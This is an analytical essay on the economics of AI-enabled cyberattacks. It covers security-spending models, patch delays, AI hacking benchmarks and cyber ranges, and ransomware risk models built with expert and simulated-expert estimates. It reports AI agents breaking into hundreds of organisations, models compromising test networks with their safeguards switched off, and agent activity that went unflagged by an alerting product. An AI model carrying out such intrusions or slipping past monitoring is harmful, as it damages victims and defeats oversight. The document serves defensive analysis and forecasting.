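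Attackers who learn from failure are much harder to stop. If each defence stops only the first attempt, an attacker can get through ten defences in 20 attempts, so defenders have to detect the attack before then. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5 percent chance of detection at each attempt. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 is less than 5 percent. Doubling the detection rate to 10 percent reduces that chance to about one in a hundred million. By the same formula, halving the detection rate to 2.5 percent makes a breach practically certain. A modest change in how well AI agents avoid detection could therefore matter far more than the price of running them.

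### How much a firm should spend

The standard model of security spending comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The model describes a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. An attack occurs with probability *t*, a successful one costs the firm *λ*, and *L* = *tλ*. Without further security, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, so the firm expects to lose *vL*. Spending *z* dollars reduces the probability of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*).

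The firm chooses *z* to maximise [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, which is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount spent on security. It should stop spending when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. Suppose a firm expects to lose $400,000, and spending $100,000 on security would halve that. Under one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, another $100,000 would prevent only about $67,000 more. The firm does best to stop at $100,000, a quarter of its original expected loss.

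Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of formulas, the best amount to spend on extra security is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect without it. The dental wholesaler expected to lose $12,000 a year after AI doubled its risk, so by this rule it should have spent at most about $4,400 more a year. Its owner spent $60,000, which would make sense only if the money also protected the firm against other attacks or the owner was willing to pay heavily to avoid a ruinous year.

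A more vulnerable firm shouldn't always spend more on security. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, the firm should spend nothing extra if attacks succeed less than about 10 percent of the time. The same is true above about 70 percent, because information that exposed is too expensive to protect. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies (2021)* extends the model to several periods and finds that a technological shift can reduce the best level of spending. AI could therefore raise losses while some firms sensibly cut their security budgets.

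The 37 percent limit does not hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's basic assumptions, a question they had left open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found formulas that meet all the assumptions but require spending of up to 50 percent. By relaxing one mathematical condition slightly, he got arbitrarily close to 100 percent. His examples start from threats that a firm can remove completely for a finite sum. If each dollar reduces the danger by nearly the same amount until none is left, the firm has little reason to stop early. An AI model that could find every flaw in a program might make complete removal a realistic aim.

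Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm cannot change the probability of an attack, but an attacker who wants a profit responds to defences. In the economy where attempts cost $1,000 and succeed 1 percent of the time, an attacker expects to gain $1,500 from an attempt on a firm worth $150,000. If the firm halves the chance of success, the expected gain falls to $750, which is less than the cost of an attempt, so attackers leave the firm alone. Its expected loss falls from $1,500 to zero, rather than to the $750 it would be if the attack still came. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity (2022)* adds a rational attacker to the model and finds that the best level of spending can jump from nothing to the full potential loss. The original model recommends too little spending for a wide range of firms.

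AI also strains the assumption of a fixed threat because it can change attack costs faster than firms set their budgets. The Gordon–Loeb model has only one period, so it doesn't address when a firm should spend. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks (2025)* extends the model so that firms can respond as attacks arrive. This flexibility helps if early attacks are a sign of later ones, but much less if the first attack a firm notices is the one that does the damage.

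### Firms that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone study what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. They cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Firms also tend to raise their security spending much more after a breach than before one.

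Murphy and Stone think this was often a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, many could earn a good living at technology companies instead, and police sometimes caught those who did serious damage. Most badly defended firms escaped because nobody had the time to attack them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all these protections by doing much of the skilled work, letting less skilled people launch attacks, and removing the habits that investigators use to recognise an attacker. Garg and Dev, in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, also predict more attackers, and a few large criminal groups that sell AI tools to the rest.

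Cheaper attacks raise losses by more than in the first example if small firms have weaker defences. Suppose that attempts on firms worth less than $1 million succeed 5 percent of the time, while larger firms keep the risk at 1 percent. With one attempt per firm, a fall in attack cost from $10,000 to $1,000 raises the number of firms worth attacking from 5,000 to 50,000. Expected losses rise from $150 million to $265 million, an increase of 77 percent instead of a third, and all of the increase falls on small firms.

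Firms also underspend on security because other people bear part of the loss. In 2017 attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, which later paid at least $380 million to compensate them, or about $2.60 a person. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the firm spent $100,000 to reduce its own expected loss of $400,000. If customers and others stood to lose another $1.2 million, the best level of spending for society would be $300,000. The extra $200,000 would prevent $400,000 of losses, but the firm has no financial reason to spend it unless the law makes it pay for the harm to others.

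### The delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix

A software company's fix protects only the machines where someone installs it. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw. At Equifax, technicians fixed most of the affected systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers entered through it two months later, and the company didn't notice until the end of July. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and an accurate list of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on it.

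Organisations are still slow to fix security flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports the rating agency's finding that they took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Attackers used to be slow to exploit new flaws as well. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that developing a working attack has a large fixed cost, so criminals who attack in bulk prefer to keep using an old one. Data on two million attack signatures supported their prediction that such criminals would be slow to start exploiting new flaws.

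AI reduces that fixed cost. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August 2026, when one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management system common in schools and offices. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into a real victim less than four hours after starting. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. In total, they broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools. The person used a cheap model whose weights anyone can download. High labour costs used to protect targets such as schools with little money.

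Suppose a firm installs a fix after 87 days. If attackers need 60 days to start using the flaw, as with WannaCry, the firm is exposed for 27 days. If they need only four, as in the August campaign, it is exposed for 83. These are two cases rather than averages, but they show that exposure can triple even when defenders are no slower. The effect has a limit, because once attackers need only four days, getting faster can add at most four more days of exposure. From then on, exposure depends mostly on how quickly defenders install fixes.

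Attackers can sometimes start before a fix exists. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed a programmer's discovery that his AI agents could find a flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, traditionally keep a flaw secret among a small group while they prepare the fix. That practice becomes much riskier if a rumour is enough for attackers to find the flaw. Firms can respond by installing updates automatically with little testing, but some updates will then break working systems, which is also a cost of AI hacking.

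### Does the larger computing budget win?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to makers of critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model kept making progress against a simulated company network as its computing budget rose, up to $12,500 per attempt. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) concluded that to protect a system, defenders must spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend. He compared this to proof of work, which some cryptocurrencies use to reward whoever does the most computation.

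The profit condition limits this contest, because attackers won't knowingly spend more on finding a flaw than it is worth to them. If breaking into a widely used piece of open-source software is worth $2 million to attackers, defenders need to spend around $2 million looking for flaws. If 10,000 firms use the software and share the cost, each pays $200. If a firm writes its own program and breaking into it is worth $50,000, the firm has to pay the whole $50,000 itself. Willison (2026) likewise concluded from Breunig's argument that open-source software becomes more valuable when its users can share the cost of securing it. But somebody has to organise the payments, and each user would prefer that the others paid.

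The programmer antirez rejects the comparison with proof of work. Enough computation will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program has a limited number of meaningfully different paths to explore, and repeated runs of the same model eventually stop finding new ones. After that, the model's ability limits what more runs can find. He cites a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that arises only when several errors combine. The weaker models he tried sometimes reported one of the errors but never identified how they fitted together. He thinks the side with better models and earlier access to them will have the advantage.

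One flaw is weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule is compatible with the institute's results, since returns may start to fall only above the budgets the institute tested. If antirez is right, the defenders' head start matters more than their budget. That head start may be short. Just Security noted that Chinese companies had repeatedly matched leading American models within months, and that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

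### Long-run gains and the cost of getting there

Mozilla makes the most confident case for defenders in *The zero-days are numbered*. Version 150 of its Firefox browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. Mozilla had previously accepted that it could not remove every flaw and had tried to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Its engineers now think they can find every flaw, because the number is finite and the model has matched the best human researchers on every type they have seen. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can produce fixes and get them to users quickly.

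Fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail, offer some precedent for this. When companies began using them, people worried that attackers would benefit more than defenders. Anthropic argues that most security tools have helped defenders more. However, a fuzzer only finds failures, and a person has to turn one into an attack. Mythos can do both, so the precedent may be less reassuring.

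A simple model can support both the hopeful view and the worried one, because better AI for both sides first helps attackers and then helps defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *s*, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*) on average. That gives attackers 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10 percent of them, 25 at 50 percent, and 9 again at 90 percent. Murphy and Stone describe a similar result by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found in 2019 that extra investment by both sides favours attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

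The formula assumes that everyone installs every fix. If only a share *f* of machines receive a fix in time, the average machine has 100 × *s* × (1 − *fs*) usable flaws. If 90 percent of machines receive fixes in time, this number peaks at about 28 as both sides find more flaws, then falls to 10 when they find everything. If only 30 percent do, it rises all the way to 70. The number keeps rising whenever fewer than half of machines receive fixes in time. The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic, since attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same flaws first, but a machine that nobody updates remains exposed however many flaws defenders find.

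Firefox normally updates itself, so Mozilla's confidence may be justified for browsers but much less so for a school's print server. Repairs have also lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within a month. Some months later VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's own list of findings and calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8 percent of them. Fewer than 10 percent had reached a maintainer. People still had to check each finding and coordinate the repair. Some of the unchecked findings may prove harmless, but human labour still seems to limit defenders, even though AI has made it less important for attackers.

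Defenders might never finish finding and fixing flaws. Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs could become too complicated for people to understand, and new flaws could appear as fast as models find old ones. Breunig expects programmers to add a separate hardening stage, in which models search each new version for flaws until the budget runs out. Even if defenders win in the long run, they will have to keep paying for that search, so most of the lasting cost of AI hacking could be defence spending rather than losses.

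## Tests that put a price on an AI attack

A forecaster needs to know what an attack costs to predict which firms are worth attacking, but victims rarely know what their attacker spent. Researchers can measure part of this cost by letting an AI model attack their own computers. They set a task with a clear finish, usually reading a hidden piece of text that the model can reach only by breaking in. They record the computing bill, repeat the task to get a success rate, and compare the result with the time or pay human experts would need.

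### Paying for failures

The cost of one successful attempt understates the cost of an attack, because the attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in twenty, each success costs $1,000 on average. In general, if an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. But an attacker with only $1,000, enough for 20 attempts, has a 36 percent chance of failing every time.

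The price also depends on how long the model is allowed to keep trying. Models read and write text in fragments of words called tokens, and developers charge by the token. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. Attempts with the larger budget cost about $10 on average. If attempts with the smaller budget cost a twenty-fifth of that, or 40 cents, each success costs $8 with the smaller budget and $33 with the larger one. The larger budget therefore makes success six times as likely, but each success is about four times as expensive. Attackers can't avoid large budgets on the hardest tasks, since about 8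 percent of the institute's tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

### Fifty dollars against a hundred thousand

The security company Wiz and Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, compared AI and human attackers. *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI agents completed tasks for under $50 in model fees that would typically cost close to $100,000 if human researchers did them.

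The companies' accounts, Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, suggest where the two totals came from. Three models from 2025 attacked ten test websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real one, and solved nine. Counting failed attempts, six of the nine cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10, so the nine together cost at most $36. Companies pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and the bounties Wiz lists for eight of the ten original flaws total $92,300.

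The $100,000 is probably a rounded total of bounties. If so, the comparison is between the cost of AI labour and the price of a human's result. A bounty depends on how much the company wants to know about the flaw, and only loosely on how long it took to find. The total also includes $12,000 for the one task that no model solved. If a tester who earns $1,000 a day needed a day for each of the nine solved tasks, the human labour would cost $9,000, still about 250 times as much as the AI. The true ratio could be higher, because human researchers also spend days on searches that find nothing.

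The models had an easier job than a real attacker because each task specified which website to attack. When the researchers gave them the whole group of websites without naming a target, the models found fewer of the flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still less than $10. The researchers also had an agent investigate a real intrusion. The agent worked for about an hour without finding how the intruder got in. A human investigator then found the answer in about five minutes.

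Better-designed agents may search more widely. Euronews (2025) described a test that Stanford University ran on its own network of 8,000 devices. An agent called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten human testers. It created extra agents to investigate each lead while it continued searching, and 82 percent of the findings it submitted were valid.

### Simulated company networks

The AI Security Institute tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete many steps in sequence. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts and, according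 to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, completed a second range that no model had solved before.

The AI succeeded in three of ten attempts, each costing up to $12,500, so each success cost up to about $42,000. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, which would put the cost per success between $19,000 and $187,000 if every attempt used its full budget. A human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for 20 hours of work. The best AI attacker in April 2026 may well have cost more than a human expert on this task, although few criminals could have hired the expert.

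By December the price had apparently fallen sharply. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two new OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The quickest run was probably cheaper than most, but even an average of $500 would be little more than 1 percent of the $42,000 estimate for April, which was for a less protected network.

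The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which would normally block many such requests. An error in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

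### Task length as a measure of progress

Cowen asked about costs two or three years ahead, and a price measured today is little help in estimating those without a trend. The usual trend is in the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes with a given probability. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured time horizons for hacking using 291 tasks and time estimates from ten professionals. Clark quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon at which models succeed half the time doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months across those released since 2024. The best two models in the study, both from early 2026, had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

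The AI Security Institute uses a stricter standard of 80 percent success. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Software work in general shows a similar pattern. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in a November 2026 report on how well models can do AI research. The best public models had reached 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. These doubling times imply very different growth over a year.

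| Estimate | Kind of task | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Over three years, the slowest of these rates would multiply the horizon by about 13 and the fastest by about 1,000. Recent results favour the faster rates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The institute's tasks can no longer measure such models well, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos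 Preview solved all six every time.

Part of the apparent progress comes from how researchers run the tests. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) gave each model a single try and put the best models' horizon at six minutes in June 2025. Going from six minutes to three hours takes about five doublings, which would take more than two years at the Lyptus rate, but Lyptus tested its three-hour models less than a year later.

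The token budget matters just as much. One model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the limit was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60 percent steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

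A longer horizon doesn't by itself make attacks cheaper, because longer tasks use more tokens. The AI Security Institute found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a human would take, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* notes that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. A billion tokens would cost about $200 at the rate implied by the institute's $10 attempts, but $125,000 at that implied by the $12,500 attempts with Mythos. This factor of 600 between two models is larger than most of the growth in the table, so a forecast of attack cost also needs a forecast of token prices.

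### Costs that the tests leave out

The criminal who attacked the dental wholesaler spent $4,000 of his $10,000 on stolen logins to ten companies. If an AI agent had done all the work for $50 per company, his computing and labour costs would have fallen twelvefold, from $6,000 to $500, but the total cost of his attack would have fallen only from $10,000 to $4,500. A test like The Last Ones leaves out the cost of logins because it begins after the attacker has got into the network.

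Finding a good target also costs money. Wiz tested agents without a set target, but every website in that test contained a flaw. Criminals have to search through firms that have no usable flaw or nothing worth stealing. After a break-in, they still have to negotiate a ransom or sell the data, and then move the money without being traced. None of these tests requires a model to do that, and none includes the risk of arrest. If an attack carries a 1 percent chance of a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $200,000 to avoid, the risk adds $2,000 to the cost, far more than the model fees in the Wiz test.

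The most important omission from these tests is probably live defenders. In the AI Security Institute's earlier cyber ranges, nobody tried to stop the model, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. In Lohn's calculations, halving the chance of detection could make a very unlikely breach almost certain, so a success rate measured without defenders may be a poor guide to attacks on a well-guarded bank, though it may be a better guide to attacks on an ordinary firm. When the institute ran AI agents against a copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. This was only one product in one exercise, and more advanced monitoring may do much better.

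*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) reviewed 19 papers and warned that set challenges may not represent real security testing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders. Unlike most of these tests, RAND's work also studied human participants. In 2025, novices and technically trained people struggled with the harder tasks even with eight hours and a chatbot. With AI agents, people without any expertise can now solve all of them. This is closer to a measure of uplift than a model's score is, because it compares what the same kind of person can do with older and newer AI.

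Criminals have used AI agents despite the omitted costs. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes the National Cyber Security Centre on recent incidents in which agents attacked many organisations in quick succession. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses with common tools, but attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost, using cheap models with downloadable weights or illegally resold access to better ones. The August campaign against print-management systems also relied on a cheap downloadable model.

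Criminals who rely on downloadable models will get today's best price only after those models catch up with the leading ones. Lyptus put the delay at 5.7 months. The AI Security Institute found a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and a shorter one since, but cautioned that downloadable models might take longer to match the leading models' recent gains. If the delay stays near six months, the $50 run on Zero Energy roughly forecasts what criminals could do in mid-2027. Running the same test on the downloadable models available then would show whether the forecast was right.

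### A unit for hardening

To forecast the benefit of hardening, it would help to know how many times more an attacker must spend once a given defence is in place. Suppose a $50 attempt on a firm succeeds one time in 20, and a second login check reduces that to one in 200. The average cost per success rises tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000, so the attack is no longer profitable for a criminal who expected to make $5,000 from the firm.

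Strengthening some defences increases an attacker's work by a known factor. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the work of trying every possible key, so ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. Each extra random lower-case letter in a password multiplies the number of possibilities by 26. The effect is harder to measure for a whole network, because an attacker can go around the strengthened part, for example by stealing a long password instead of guessing it.

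The Wiz and Lyptus studies can't provide a multiplier for networks because they varied the models and kept the targets fixed. The institute's ranges come closer, but Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one control. The results do show that such a multiplier could quickly go out of date. Zero Energy's defences stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, but GPT-6 Astra got past them in every completed run. Within months, a firm that had bought those defences because of the first result would have been overestimating their value.

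Researchers could measure a defence's effect directly by running the same model against the same network with the defence switched on and then off. With 100 attempts under each condition, a drop in the success rate from 50 percent to 25 percent would be clearly distinguishable from chance. At $50 an attempt, the computing would cost $10,000, and building a realistic network would cost much more. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment for each important defence and each new generation of models. In April the AI Security Institute said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents, which could provide these measurements if it published results with and without each control. Until someone publishes such results, damage estimates that start from benchmark scores will rely mostly on guesswork about how much defences reduce the attacker's measured success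 rate.

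## Risk models that multiply steps into a damage figure

A risk model splits a harm into steps, gives each step a number and combines the numbers into an estimate of damage. To turn a benchmark score into dollars, researchers estimate how much more often attackers would succeed at each step with an AI that reaches that score. SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, has published the most detailed example for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from an amateur altering invoices to a state stealing missile designs.

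*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with six steps. Researchers choose a scenario, split it into factors and estimate a baseline for each factor. They then choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmarks, and ask experts how each factor would change as scores on them rise. Finally, they combine the answers into a range of yearly losses. Developers' capability thresholds describe what an AI can do but not how much damage would follow. The method is meant to let researchers estimate that damage. For example, they might say they are 90 percent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI passes a given score.

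*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, treats SaferAI's method and a proposal from Berkeley as the foundation of the field. Other groups also build risk models, including GovAI, whose *Threat Modeling* series has one by Halstead and Righetti for worms that destroy data.

### From ten gangs to $102 million

Murray and colleagues publish one of their nine baselines in full. In it, a gang of about ten people with a budget of about $1 million attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. The gang breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing program, copies the firm's data and then locks its files. It rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group, which takes about 20 percent of each ransom.

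The researchers estimate the number of such gangs by starting with 700 "affiliates", the criminals who rent ransomware. They assume that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40 percent of the gangs attack firms of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and lock data, and that 29 percent of the remaining gangs break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs worldwide, with a 90 percent range of one to 40.

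They estimate the number of attempts each gang makes per year in three ways. Ten people have enough working time for about 150, records of past attacks suggest 350, and a gang would need 400 to earn enough to keep its members motivated. They choose 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

To estimate the gang's chance of success, they use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. The gang has to succeed at every step, so its overall chance is the product of its chances at each step.

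| Step | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 21% |
| Explore the network | 85% | 18% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 12% |
| Collect valuable data | 90% | 10% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 9.4% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Lock the files | 80% | 6.4% |

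A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, of which $650,000 is recovery, including lost business. The other $165,000 is the ransom averaged over all victims, about 30 percent of whom pay an average of $550,000. If ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has a 6.4 percent chance of success, and each success costs the victim roughly $0.8 million, losses total $102 million a year.

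The calculation is easy to check, but it treats affiliates inconsistently. The estimate of 350 attempts per gang comes from evidence that LockBit, a large ransomware group, had about three victims a year for each affiliate. Murray and colleagues treat those affiliates as individuals, so a gang of ten would have about 35 victims, which requires 350 attempts at a 10 percent success rate. But when they count gangs, they assume that nearly a third of affiliates are whole gangs. If the LockBit affiliates were gangs too, the estimate would fall to about 35 attempts per gang, and estimated losses would fall from $102 million to $18 million.

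A cross-check supports the higher figure. In the model, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. The researchers assume that about 3,000 people work as affiliates, which brings the total across all gangs to roughly $600 million, not far from the $813 million that Chainalysis first reported for 2024. With only 35 attempts per gang, the total would be about $110 million.

Even if the $102 million figure is right, it is about 0.02 percent of GovAI's $500 billion baseline. Adding up nine such scenarios could not answer Cowen, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that covering much more of the total would take many more models. They had to narrow each scenario to make its numbers easier to estimate.

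### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The baseline assumes that attackers get no meaningful help from AI. To estimate the uplift from AI, the researchers had to link benchmark scores to the factors in the model. No data provide this link, so they used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements from specialists. The two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

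Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part in a form of Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, see one another's reasons and then revise. For each factor, the experts imagined an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, then led an online discussion, after which the experts made their final estimates. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 sets of estimates in each round.

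The discussion revealed disagreements that a single loss figure would have hidden. Some experts expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier to entry. They argued that LockBit had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates, and that victims pay more readily when they recognise a gang's name. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

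The study covered only the small-firm ransomware model and took about eight weeks and $10,000. At that price, human estimates for all nine models would cost about $90,000, which is very little for a question about billions of dollars. Finding people who know both AI and cybersecurity and will give up the time is probably harder than finding the money.

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues relied entirely on simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, such as malware analyst and network defender, and asked it for estimates in each role. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach in general because language models were trained on much of the technical literature and are cheap and fast enough to use on many more questions.

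The small-firm model allowed a direct comparison of simulated experts with humans. The simulated experts' probabilities of success at each step were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of losses, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the estimates together. If the simulated experts put gangs, attempts and harm each 70 percent below the human estimates, the human total would be about 37 times theirs. The two groups' actual estimates of the increase due to AI sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

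The humans could also be wrong. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, which is a similar mistake. Nobody has yet compared either group's estimates with what attackers later did. Until someone does, the tenfold disagreement on the one scenario that both groups estimated is a good reason to distrust the dollar figures for the other eight.

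### How much AI adds

The researchers combined the estimates using a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and records the result. Repeating this 100,000 times shows how likely different levels of loss are, given the experts' uncertainty.

The published results for small-firm ransomware come from the simulated experts. The middle column below describes attackers with unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025, and the last column describes an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Each cell gives the most likely value and, where available, the 90 percent range.

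| Factor | Baseline | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) | 4.4% (1.3–18%) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.8 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.5 million) |
| Yearly losses | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

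The baseline column multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the other two columns give the most likely result of the simulation. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 added only $1 million or made attacks less likely to succeed. The two methods give different results when the ranges are lopsided. For most of the uncertain steps, the range extends further below the most likely value than above it, and a single low draw can pull down the whole product.

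Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases gives a fairer comparison. Estimated losses rise from $104 million, before rounding, to about $260 million with the AI of late 2025, and to about $590 million with an AI that solves both benchmarks. The first increase, about 2.5 times, is the product of four smaller ones: 20 percent more gangs, 8 percent more attempts per gang, a 71 percent higher chance of success and 12 percent more harm per success.

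Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in phishing of employees by amateurs. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a larger one. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time might slow down or mislead skilled attackers.

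Part of that fall is probably an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave. If the baseline number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be as high as 40, the average is well above 10. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but gives a range of 8 to 12, the average drops to 10. The researchers found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which would make AI look less harmful than their most likely values suggest.

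The increase of 2.5 times assumes that every gang uses the best AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond, so it isn't a forecast for 2025. Claimed ransomware attacks actually rose by 50 percent that year, while payments barely changed. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### How errors multiply

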